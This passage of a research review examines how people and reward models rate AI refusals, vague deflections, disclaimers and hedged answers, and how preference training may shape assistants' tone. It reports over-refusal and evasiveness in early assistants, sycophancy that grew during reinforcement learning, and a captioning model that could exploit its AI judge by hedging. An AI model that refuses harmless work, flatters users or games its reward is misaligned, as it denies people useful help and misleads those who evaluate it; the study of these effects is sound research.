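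In the same experiment, each assistant repeated the question before answering, and half of these repetitions were garbled. Garbling did make people less likely to say they would follow the advice. They would follow it in 21 of 64 trials after a garbled repetition, compared with 33 of 64 after an accurate one. A garbled question is a reason to doubt that particular answer, whereas participants described the disclaimer as a canned statement that would have been there whatever they had asked.

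Denecke and Gabarron found no consistent link between disclaimers and wanting a second opinion. The share of people who would seek one ranged from 50% to 89% across replies with a disclaimer and from 41% to 88% across those without. The replies also differed in accuracy and in the illness they covered, so the overlap doesn't show that disclaimers have no effect. The highest figure, 89%, was for a reply that carried a disclaimer but told people to ignore their heartburn because heartburn is never dangerous. For that reply, 77% of people disagreed that the advice was accurate, and many of them would probably have wanted a second opinion even without the disclaimer.

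A warning on every medical answer would also not help readers tell the right dose from the wrong one, because it would appear under "8 tablets" as well as "12 tablets". Some participants in Bickmore and colleagues' study also said they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time. "Check the daily limit on the packet" would be more useful than "consult a doctor", because it directs readers to the fact that exposes the mistake. But it also adds information, so a rater who preferred that version might be rewarding the better advice rather than the cautious tone.

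All of this assumes that the reader is the person at risk and wants to avoid harm. If someone asks how to poison a neighbour, full instructions labelled "for educational purposes only" are as dangerous as the same instructions without that label. Leaving out the instructions would reduce the danger, but that changes the answer's content.

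## Deflection and refusal: ratings of answers that withhold content

A deflection removes some or all of an answer's content, whereas a warning leaves that content in place. Comparing a deflection with a full answer therefore can't isolate the effect of tone, because a low rating may reflect only the missing information.

Two replies that withhold the same information can still form a content-controlled pair. "I can't answer that" and "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that" leave the reader equally uninformed, so only the manner of refusing can explain a difference in ratings. If one reply adds a reason, such as "because my sources conflict", the pair is only nearly content-controlled, since the reason tells the reader something about the topic. Offering help with a related subject adds more information, and a vague partial answer can add a great deal.

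### Five replies to the same request

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans make 3,840 evaluations of chatbot replies. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each of 20 requests:

- a direct refusal, with no elaboration
- an explained refusal, which gave a reason
- a redirection, which declined but offered related information
- "partial compliance", which seemed cooperative but was deliberately vague or incomplete
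- a full answer.

The partial reply deflects the question and gives no sign of withholding anything. An example in the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o begins, "These processes typically involve several chemical reactions under varying temperature conditions".

The requests were neutral, and each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. Someone asking how to light a fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip, or might be planning a crime and want to be able to burn the evidence. Each person saw each of the four ways of withholding an answer once, and saw a full answer four times. The published regression results imply these average ratings on 7-point scales:

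| Reply | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Ethical appropriateness, benign motive | Ethical appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Vague partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

With both motives combined, people were 3.45 points less satisfied with a direct refusal than with a full answer, but only 1.41 points less satisfied with a vague reply. Zheng and colleagues measured seven reactions, including satisfaction, frustration and willingness to use the chatbot again. Across these, the difference from a full answer was 59% to 84% smaller for the vague reply than for the direct refusal.

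The vague reply contained information that the refusals lacked, so its polite avoidance of the word "no" may not fully explain how people rated it. People noticed the difference in content. When asked how far the chatbot had complied with the request, they rated the vague reply 1.34 points below the full answer and the other three replies between 3.13 and 4.18 points below it. One of the requests was about the benefits of a balanced diet, which a few generalities would largely answer.

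Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing the vague reply with the same reply plus a sentence stating that details have been left out. Zheng and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their experiment shows that people prefer some information to none, but not whether they also dislike being told that they have been refused.

### Malicious motives and harmless questions

People preferred full answers even when they were imagining a malicious motive. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern concerning, but it does not show that people want chatbots to help criminals, because the participants were playing a part and the researchers had screened every reply to exclude harmful content. Someone who imagined wanting to destroy evidence, for example, was rating ordinary advice about lighting a fire, so a refusal would have prevented little harm.

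The question about ethical appropriateness asked people to consider how well the reply balanced being helpful with avoiding potential harm, given their motive. This is different from perceived safety, and people did not rate harmlessness separately. A refusal could therefore lose points for being unhelpful even if the rater thought it perfectly safe.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, a malicious motive lowered the rating of the full answer by about 0.3 points and raised that of the direct refusal by about 1.1, but people still rated the full answer as more appropriate. The paper concludes that motive had a negligible effect on people's reactions. This is true only of the average across all replies, where a malicious motive changed ethical appropriateness by 0.07 points.

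The paper also reports that people with a malicious motive reacted worse to refusals than people with a benign one. The averages in the table mostly show the opposite. The claim is based on a regression that includes the motive, the kind of reply and whether the two matched. The motive and the kind of reply together determine whether they matched, so the regression cannot give each effect a unique value. It can still give unique values for the averages that the effects add up to.

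The design may also have exaggerated the dislike of refusals. For half of the participants, the chatbot answered benign requests and refused malicious ones, and for the other half it did the reverse. Participants whose benign requests were refused also saw the chatbot help with malicious ones, which probably added to their annoyance.

### Giving a reason

Comparing refusals that withhold the same answer is a fairer test of how their wording affects ratings. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one about requests the model was technically unable to fulfil and the other about requests its policies ruled out. The baseline was a brief denial with no reason. A factual denial gave a reason, an opinionated one stressed that the request was inappropriate, and a diverting one steered the user to another topic.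 People found the brief denial the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting denial, but it offers something in place of the missing answer, so they could again have been responding to content.

Explained refusals also scored higher than direct ones in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, by 0.77 points for satisfaction and 1.53 for transparency. The gain in transparency is unsurprising because explaining a refusal makes it more transparent. GPT-4o wrote each reply separately, with instructions to vary the phrasing, so the two kinds of refusal also differed in length and wording.

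Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, controlled the wording much more tightly. They showed each of 599 Americans 18 questions with an AI's replies, some of which were refusals. The bare refusal was "I am unable to answer that question", or the same sentence with "I'm". The explained version added only "as I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" or "as I found conflicting information".

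Explaining refusals helped more when the AI refused less often. When it refused two of the 18 questions, explanations raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a 5-point scale, which was still close to the bottom. When it refused four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Repeated wording, rather than the frequency of refusals, may have caused the difference. People in the low-refusal group saw each of the two explanations once, while those in the high-refusal group saw each twice, word for word. An explanation may have looked like boilerplate the second time. An experiment with four differently worded explanations could show whether people lose patience with refusals or with repeated wording.

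The gain that Nahar and colleagues found with reasons about missing evidence may not carry over to refusals on ethical grounds. A person who accepts "I found conflicting information" might take "that would be wrong" as an accusation. Ethical reasons were common in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, including several from 2026. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, such as the harm that the act would cause, and about another 23% gave no reason.

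Li and colleagues also found that apologies appeared in more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024, but in no more than 4% by early 2026. None of these rating studies isolated the effect of "I'm sorry", although the phrase would be well suited to a content-controlled experiment because it adds no information.

### A false answer or no answer

Nahar and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to compare refusals with wrong answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a true and a false answer to each question, on subjects such as health, law and geography, and the researchers checked the answers. Each participant saw only one reply to any question. A fifth of the participants saw no refusals, and the rest saw a mix of true answers, false answers and refusals.

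People were most satisfied with true answers (roughly 3.8 out of 5), then false ones (3.0), then refusals (1.4), with these averages inferred from the reported differences. They also rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and in particular on getting a definite answer.

This doesn't mean that people preferred answers they knew to be wrong. Many participants must have thought the false answers at least partly right, since the average accuracy rating for them was about 3.1, just above the middle of the scale. An answer that may well be right is more useful than no answer if a mistake does little harm, and in this experiment mistakes had no consequences. A better test would compare satisfaction with refusals to satisfaction with only those false answers that a participant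 had rated 1 or 2 for accuracy.

The wording of the question also made low ratings for refusals more likely. Participants rated how satisfied they were "with the AI's answer", and a refusal contains no answer, so someone who thought the AI was right to refuse could still choose the lowest score.

Nahar and colleagues found no sign that an AI's admitting it can't answer some questions has a compensating benefit, such as leading people to infer that it is more careful about the ones it does answer. People gave the remaining answers about the same accuracy ratings whether the AI refused never, rarely or often. Refusals also did not make those answers seem more confident or help people tell true answers from false ones.

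The averages fit this account closely. Without refusals, mean satisfaction per reply was 3.38. If 16 replies kept that average and two explained refusals scored 1.91, the new mean would be

(16 × 3.38 + 2 × 1.91) / 18 = 3.22.

The observed figure was 3.21. The refusals accounted for practically the whole drop, and satisfaction with the other replies neither rose nor fell.

The five groups did not differ significantly in their final ratings of the system as a whole, on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness. People may dislike individual refusals without thinking worse of a system that occasionally refuses. The exception was people with a strong need for cognitive closure, which is a desire for definite answers. Those one standard deviation above the average rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the ones that did. They were also somewhat worse at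 distinguishing true answers from false ones (a gap of 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people one standard deviation below the average), which made them more vulnerable to the system's mistakes.

### Removing or blurring the doubtful parts

Instead of refusing a whole question, an AI that is unsure of a few details can leave them out, make them vague, or mark them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared these options in an experiment with 148 employees of their own company. Participants played journalists and read ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people, with a link to Wikipedia for checking. Human annotators had already labelled every claim as true or false, and about 43% were false.

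Each participant saw one of five versions of the biography. One was unmarked. One highlighted the false parts, and another the true parts. The fourth replaced the false parts with "[..]". The fifth made them vaguer, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". The scores are out of 5.

| Version | Trust in the AI | Perceived correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
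| Unmarked | 3.22 | 3.15 | 3.45 |
| False parts highlighted | 3.23 | 2.78 | 3.39 |
| True parts highlighted | 3.31 | 3.17 | 3.61 |
| False parts removed | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.07 |
| False parts blurred | 3.87 | 3.78 | 3.43 |

Versions with the false parts removed or blurred received significantly more trust and higher perceived correctness than any version that left them in. But those two versions were also more accurate, because the researchers had taken out the errors. People who judge accuracy well would give them higher scores anyway, so the scores are not evidence that concealment itself makes an answer more convincing.

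The unmarked and highlighted versions had identical text, so comparing them does control for content. Highlighting the false parts lowered perceived correctness from 3.15 to 2.78, although this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, readers who saw the warning colours judged the text, which was nearly half wrong, more accurately. A developer who chose the version rated most correct would still reject the highlighted one.

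Do and Geyer found no significant loss from removing text and conclude that hiding doubtful content preserves the perceived quality of an answer, but the completeness scores are weak support for this. Removal had the lowest completeness score of all, and with about 30 people per group, a rough 95% interval for the change from the unmarked version runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 0.1. Participants also knew almost nothing about the people in the biographies, so they could hardly notice if even the most important event of someone's life was missing.

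The experiment also assumed perfect knowledge of which facts were false. A real assistant would sometimes blur a true statement, and the result would read just as smoothly. Do and Geyer acknowledge that real systems could hide correct information, but their participants never rated an answer in which that had happened. The favourable ratings therefore apply only to deflections that remove mistakes.

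### How the rating question chooses the winner

Refusals scored poorly when researchers asked people how satisfied they were. Evasive replies from early AI assistants scored well because developers asked raters a different question.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes an assistant that Anthropic trained on separate human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and compared pairs of its replies. The trained assistant often refused controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

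*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's later account, attributes this to crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests because a reply such as "I can't answer that" is completely harmless. The paper also mentions, as a possible cause, that workers had picked the more *harmful* reply at each step. That choice identifies bad replies but gives a rater no way to favour a thoughtful refusal over an empty one.

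Anthropic then changed the instructions for its comparison tests, telling workers to choose the more nuanced, open and thoughtful reply over the more evasive one when both were similarly harmless. Under the new instructions, the assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless had a much smaller lead in harmlessness over one trained only to be helpful. Its harmlessness scores also fell late in training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive and that the new instructions penalized this.

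This account is plausible, but it does not come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic had also improved the underlying models and changed its supplier of crowdworkers. It did not have raters apply both sets of instructions to the same replies, which would have shown how much the wording of the question mattered.

In another experiment from the paper, Bai and colleagues had a model revise its own harmful answers up to four times. In one example, the first answer recommends an app for breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the revision advises against doing so. Two reward models, each trained only on human choices, then scored the same replies. The harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while the helpfulness scores fell. The obvious reason is that the raters behind the two models were asked different questions, though they had also seen different kinds of requests.

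The human ratings in Zheng and colleagues show a smaller reversal. Explained refusals averaged 4.5 for ethical appropriateness and redirections 4.3, but redirections scored higher for helpfulness, at 2.6 to 2.3. The same people rated the same replies on both questions. The published tests compare each kind of reply only with the full answer, so these small differences may be noise.

An invented example shows how a vague reply can win or lose without any change in its wording. Suppose that a rater scores three replies to a risky request from 0 to 10:

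| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 9 | 3 |
| Vague deflection | 5 | 8 |
| Open refusal | 1 | 10 |

If the rater gives harmlessness a weight of w and helpfulness a weight of 1 − w, the overall scores are

- full answer: 9 − 6w
- vague deflection: 5 + 3w
- open refusal: 1 + 9w.

The full answer scores highest when w, the weight on harmlessness, is below about 0.44, the deflection when w is between 0.44 and 0.67, and the refusal when w is above that. Asking raters about satisfaction moves w towards 0, and asking about harmlessness moves it towards 1. When the question is "Which reply is better?", each rater chooses a weight, so two raters can agree on every score in the table and still prefer different replies.

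With a harmless request, all three replies would score 10 for harmlessness, and the full answer would win at any weight below 1. The situation in Zheng and colleagues is similar, because the researchers had removed anything harmful from the replies. At a weight of exactly 1 the replies would tie, and Anthropic's new instruction provided a way to break such ties.

Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the replies. Among the ways of withholding an answer, people liked the vague reply best, but the models often ranked it last. Several models ranked the direct refusal first when the motive was malicious. The raters whose choices trained these models may have given harmlessness more weight than the study's participants did, or the models may have learned to recognize a refusal more easily than a tactful evasion. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

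## From controlled ratings to claims about preference data

The experiments so far measured how people react to particular answers. Many people draw a much broader conclusion from results like these, that AI assistants sound sure of themselves because raters penalized answers that expressed doubt. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters penalize answers that admit uncertainty, that reward models learn to score such answers lower, and that training models to maximize those scores produces assistants that assert things by default.

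Getting from the experiments to that conclusion takes five premises:

1. The people who produce preference data react to hedges as study participants do.
2. An answer that scores lower by itself also loses when raters compare it with another answer.
3. The effect shows up in the choices that developers actually collect.
4. Reward models learn this reaction to hedges, and not some other pattern in the same choices.
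5. Training against the reward model then changes how the assistant talks.

Any one of these could fail while the others hold. For example, raters might dislike hedges, but if the two answers in most pairs hedge equally, that dislike will rarely determine which answer they prefer.

### Who the raters are and what they may look up

Some raters work under rules that ought to restrain a dislike of hedging, such as Wang and colleagues' guideline on questions with no definite answer, but others get almost no rules. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed crowdworkers a user's false belief with two replies and asked only which was better. One reply agreed with the belief, and the other corrected it and explained the mistake. The researchers told the workers not to check facts elsewhere. Five workers judged each of 266 misconceptions, which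 gave 1,330 comparisons.

The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. For each misconception, the competing answer was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 persuasive defences of the false claim, all written by a model.

Raters who can't look anything up must rely mostly on the wording and what they already know. They therefore probably penalize hedging more than raters who check the facts, as Warren and colleagues' results also suggest. Sharma and colleagues deliberately ruled out checking because they wanted to know how well non-experts can supervise a model in a field they don't know. Their workers did not produce the public training data that the same paper analyses, so the instructions are an example of a rating task, not evidence of what commercial ones usually look like.

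Raters also know that they are judging a machine, which can affect how sure it seems. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments from the University of Waterloo and University College London that matched the behaviour of a supposed human and a supposed AI. The behaviour consisted of choices rather than written answers. In the first experiment, 113 people watched another person and a robot pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. Accuracy and response times followed the same rules for both, yet people rated the robot's confidence at 54 out of 100 and the person's at 46.

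The gap was about the same (57 against 48) when the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm". It was smaller for questions about which of two countries has more people (63 against 59), and there was no overall gap in naming the emotion on a face.

Preference raters and participants in AI experiments both know they are judging AI, so the AI label alone gives no reason to expect the two groups to react differently. The label is more of a problem when applying research on human advisers, such as Gaertig and Simmons's, to AI. A plain statement may sound surer from a machine than from a person, and a hedge may then seem more out of place.

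Experience could still make the two groups respond differently, though. In the last experiment, 57 people first watched one algorithm choose correctly 79% of the time and another 54%. Both then performed at 65%, but people still rated the formerly better one as more confident (58.9 against 55.1). Someone who has spent months catching a model's mistakes may likewise judge its sentences differently from someone in a single online study. Colombatto and Fleming asked how confident each agent seemed, not how good its answers were, so their results don't show whether experienced raters would mind hedges more or less.

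People who rate other people's conversations with AI seem to give similar scores, on average, to those the original users gave. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, took 100 exchanges from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate the replies in their own chats with AI models, and had outsiders rate the same replies. The outsiders' average was within half a point of the original users' on a 100-point scale. Similar averages could still hide disagreements about individual replies, and the researchers had removed anything offensive or distressing. Study participants look like a fair stand-in for crowdworkers who judge quickly and without sources, but nobody seems to have compared them with experts, or with trained raters who have a rubric and time to check.

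### From a lower score to a lost comparison

Most of the hedging experiments asked people to score or judge one answer at a time, but most preference data consists of choices between two. Broukhim and colleagues collected both from the same people, who scored two replies from 1 to 100 and then picked a winner or declared a tie. For written replies, the two scores differed by 41.7 points on average when people picked a winner and by 3.3 points when they declared a tie. So people do tend to pick a winner when they score two replies very differently.

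A hedge is unlikely to make a difference of 40 points. In Kim and colleagues' medical study, first-person hedges lowered people's confidence in the AI's answers by 0.29 on a scale from 1 to 5. That is equivalent to about 7 points on a 100-point scale, which is much closer to the gap in a typical tie than in a typical win. Such a penalty could go unrecorded if raters may declare ties, but it could decide nearly every otherwise equal pair if they must choose.

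Suppose a hedge lowers an answer's score by 7 points, and everything else that affects the difference between two scores is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of s. The hedged answer then loses with probability Φ(7/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the answers differ substantially in content and s is 28, the hedged one loses 60% of the time. If they are the same apart from the hedge and s is 5, it loses 92% of the time. The penalty is 7 points in both cases, so we can't tell from a study of single scores how often people would choose the unhedged answer.

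Seeing both versions also gives raters new information. A person who reads only "I think the library closes at six" may wonder whether it does. If the reply beside it states flatly that the library closes at six, the two agree, and the rater has less reason to doubt either. But the hedge is also easier to notice, because it is the only difference between the replies. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, because none of the experiments on hedged AI answers described so far had raters choose between matched versions. Gaertig and Simmons did have people choose between human advisers, and most chose the one whose advice included the uncertainty.

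There may be no fixed rule for converting scores into choices. When Broukhim and colleagues had other people listen to the same replies instead of reading them, the declared winner led by an average of 27.9 points, compared with 41.7 among readers. Listeners and readers favoured the same reply on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Many of those pairs were close, and agreement rose for the clearer ones, so part of the disagreement is noise. Individual scores were also noisy. On a reliability scale from 0 to 1, a single reader's scores came to 0.24, and the average of about nine readers came to 0.74.

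If a study does collect choices between matched versions, the Bradley-Terry formula provides a convenient unit for the penalty. Suppose raters choose the plain version over the hedged one 60 times out of 100. The difference between the two scores is then the log-odds of that choice:

r_plain − r_hedged = ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405.

Now take a better answer, one that would beat its rival 82% of the time if it were worded plainly. Its lead is ln(0.82 / 0.18) = 1.516. Adding the hedge cuts the lead to 1.516 − 0.405 = 1.111, and the answer's chance of winning becomes

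1 / (1 + e^−1.111) = 75%.

The same penalty takes more or less away depending on how close the contest was.

| Chance of winning when plain | Chance of winning when hedged |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 82% | 75% |
| 95% | 93% |

Raters usually still prefer a clearly better answer when it is hedged, but a slightly better one loses its advantage. The calculation assumes that a hedge lowers ratings by the same amount whatever it qualifies. Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle study is a reason to doubt this, because hedges that reflected the AI's own uncertainty lowered ratings of right choices more than ratings of wrong ones.

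### Counting hedges in real choices

Zhou and colleagues looked for hedges and boosters in four public datasets: two from OpenAI (one of them about summaries), Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, and a set of synthetic instructions. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones, and boosters in 2.72% and 2.95%. Both differences were statistically significant.

In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with boosters. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with boosters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not towards certainty.

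The data support the first half of that conclusion. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because plain texts beat both boosted and hedged texts by 9%. Boosted and hedged texts should therefore roughly tie with each other, yet boosted texts beat hedged ones by 8%. The three results come from different sets of texts, so something other than the markers probably contributed.

The size of the effect is easier to judge after converting the counts into a win rate. Each pair has one chosen and one rejected text, and pairs in which both texts hedge, or neither does, add equally to the two totals. Therefore

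(hedged share of rejected texts) − (hedged share of chosen texts) = d × (1 − 2w),

where d is the share of pairs in which exactly one text hedges, and w is how often the hedged text wins those pairs. The left side is 0.55 percentage points. If hedges fell independently on the two texts in a pair, d would be about 9% and w about 47%, a split of 53 to 47 against the hedge. Hedges more likely cluster, because an uncertain question tends to draw them from both sides. If d were only 5%, the split would be about 55.5 to 44.5. Both are a good deal milder than 60 to 40.

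The value of d depends mostly on which models wrote the answers, and it determines how much a dislike of hedging can affect a dataset. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 pairs of otherwise equal answers, with raters who consistently favour the plain one 60 to 40.

| How the answers hedge | Pairs that differ in hedging | Extra wins for plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers in a pair always match | 0 | 0 |
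| Each answer hedges 5% of the time, independently | 950 | 95 |
| Half of the pairs differ | 5,000 | 500 |
| One model always hedges, the other never does | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The raters are the same in every row, but someone who looked only at the totals would see no bias in the first dataset and a serious bias in the last.

However, a reward model can still learn the penalty when hedging is rare. The 950 pairs that differ still split 60 to 40, so the best estimate of the penalty remains 0.405, with a margin of error of about 0.13. In a dataset a tenth of the size, with 95 such pairs, the margin would be about 0.41, and the penalty would be barely distinguishable from zero.

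This arithmetic can't show that the hedges caused the losses, because raters saw whole answers, and hedged answers may differ from plain ones in other ways. In a web-search answer, "it seems" may mean that the model found no good source. In a summary, "perhaps" may come from the original text, in which case including it makes the summary more faithful. In the harmlessness data, hedges may appear in half-refusals. The imaginary raters from the first section, who cared only about correctness, chose plain answers 70% of the time, so a split of 53 to 47 could easily come from raters who are indifferent to hedges, or even slightly like them.

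Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of tone from the effects of some features that accompany it. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more relevant or more "authoritative and assertive". A logistic regression estimated how much each feature contributed to the raters' choices with the other features held constant. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out pairs, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data.

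No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, or roughly 0.24 in log-odds. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, and in some checks an authoritative tone predicted choices even better. The counts showed no preference for boosters such as "definitely", which is compatible with this result because an answer can sound authoritative without them.

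Even so, the regression is weak evidence about hedging. It controls only for features that GPT-4 labelled, so a factual error that GPT-4 missed is still a confounder. The definition of an authoritative answer also included the possibility that the answer might not adequately express nuance, which mixes confident wording with missing content. The real data are consistent with a small penalty for hedges but don't demonstrate one.

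### What reward models pick up

A reward model learns whatever predicts raters' choices, whether or not it caused them. If a reward model could detect hedges but not errors, it would learn a hedging penalty of ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 from the 70–30 split among raters who cared only about correctness, even though those raters didn't mind hedges. That is about twice the penalty in the 60–40 example.

Something like this seems to happen with jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that dataset, answers with jargon were preferred to answers without it 54.4% of the time. The researchers then used the RATE procedure to make pairs that differed mainly in jargon. People chose the version with more jargon only 20.9% of the time, but the reward models scored it higher 47.5% of the time. Perhaps jargon tends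 to accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so the reward models learned to reward the jargon as well as the expertise.

The researchers did the same for length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a clearer positive correlation with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). But people and reward models favored lists about equally.

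These correlations are good evidence that a reward model's preferences can differ from people's, and even run in the opposite direction, but they are not evidence about hedging, which was not among the five features. Vagueness is the closest of the five, but one of the paper's examples of a vague answer, which says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", contains no hedge and sounds fully confident. The reward models preferred vague versions about 61% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of those pairs. If anything, training against these reward models would encourage confident generalities, which is a different fault from the one in the argument.

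Zhou and colleagues tested how a reward model scores hedges. They used an open model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on the same datasets in which they had counted hedges. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's". The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for boosters and −1.86 for hedges.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged openings would mean that the plain one is preferred 99.7% of the time. The counts from the training data imply a rate of about 53% to 56%. Either the reward model greatly amplified a faint pattern, or the test was too artificial for the scores to mean much. The second is a serious possibility because the replies stopped before naming a city, and the training data must have contained few answers like that. A fairer test would score complete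 answers, right and wrong, with and without the hedge.

Another result from the reward model behind Claude 2 could be mistaken for a penalty on expressing doubt. Sharma and colleagues used the model to compare persuasive defences of a misconception with short corrections such as "That seems wrong to me", and it scored the defence higher 95% of the time. The corrections were tentative, but they were also a single sentence with no explanation, while the defences were a full paragraph. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the defence, although for the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The reward model was trained on AI judgments of harmlessness as well as human judgments of helpfulness, so its scores don't reflect human preferences alone.

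Developers can also change which answers a reward model chooses without changing the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which a rejected answer had been rewritten to be vaguer. After this training, the reward models chose vague versions about 30 percentage points less often (95% interval 16.5 to 43.2). A developer could use the same method to make a reward model choose hedged answers more or less often. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a wider range of hedged and confident answers to preference data, but warn that simply swapping the labels on existing pairs might introduce new biases.

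### From the reward model to the assistant

The best-known comparison of tone before and after preference training is also from Zhou and colleagues, using models available in 2023. They compared a base model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family with a version trained on examples of following instructions and a version with RLHF, and the base versions of Llama 2 with the chat versions. When asked to express their certainty, the models without RLHF produced more hedges than boosters, while the reverse was true of the models with RLHF.

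This seems inconsistent with the rest of the paper, because neither the raters nor the reward model preferred boosters to plain statements. The wording of the prompts probably explains the difference. Some prompts told the model to include a hedge or a booster, which ruled out a plain answer, and the reward model scored boosters above hedges. With the basic prompt, which did not mention certainty, only 5% of answers contained any marker. A penalty on hedges would therefore produce mostly plain answers in everyday use, and boosters only when the prompt asked for a hedge or a booster. Since people tend to take plain answers as confident, an assistant trained this way could mislead them without ever saying that it was certain.

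The comparison has weaknesses as evidence for the full argument. The Llama 2 chat models had gone through both instruction training and RLHF, so the change could have come from either. The GPT-3 versions separate the two stages, but they all belong to one model family from one company. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues probed was not used to train any of these assistants. Their paper therefore supports several steps of the argument, but with evidence from different models. Hosking and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 with Command is no better at isolating the effect of human feedback.

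Knowing which answers a reward model scores highly is also not enough to predict what training will do. Sharma and colleagues measured several kinds of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, while optimizing answers against the reward model behind Claude 2. Two kinds became less common when they generated up to 32 answers and kept the one with the highest score, but some kinds became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Sycophancy was present before that stage, so earlier training had probably contributed to it. Training could affect tone just as inconsistently, and much of a model's confident manner may come from the confident prose it first learns from.

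Newer training methods add another possible cause of overconfidence, unrelated to raters. Many developers now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer to a problem is right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out that the standard version rewards declining to answer no more than answering wrongly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by declining.

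To see whether instructions could correct this, the researchers told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them not to answer. The questions covered school mathematics, medicine and advanced science. If a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Even with the penalties stated, the models seldom followed a dependable policy of abstaining. Hedging is a separate matter from abstaining. A program that checks only the final answer gives "probably 12" and "12" the same reward, so training with it neither encourages nor discourages hedging.

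Some rewards would encourage hedging if developers did nothing to prevent it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to caption images using an AI judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model could exploit this judge by hedging systematically, so the method penalizes excess hedging directly. Each caption is allowed a certain number of hedging words, such as "possibly" and "seems", depending on its length. Every hedge beyond that number multiplies the reward by e^−0.1, or about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. If the trained model rarely hedges, that is at least partly because of a penalty its designers chose, regardless of what human raters might have thought of the hedges.

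Developers' decisions can also change an assistant's manner quickly. The apologies that Li and colleagues counted almost disappeared from OpenAI's and Anthropic's refusals in about two years, and raters' feelings about "I'm sorry" are unlikely to have changed that much in that time.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that traces how human choices between hedged and plain answers affect a reward model and, through it, a recent assistant. Researchers could run one by collecting choices between hedged and plain versions of the same answers and adding them to an ordinary preference dataset. They would train one reward model on the raters' actual choices and a second on the same data, adjusted so that the hedged and plain versions win equally often. They would then train two copies of one language model, each with a different reward model, and count how often each copy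 hedges on questions it gets right and on questions it gets wrong. If the first copy hedged less than the second, the raters' reaction to hedges would be the reason, because the two copies' training would otherwise be identical.
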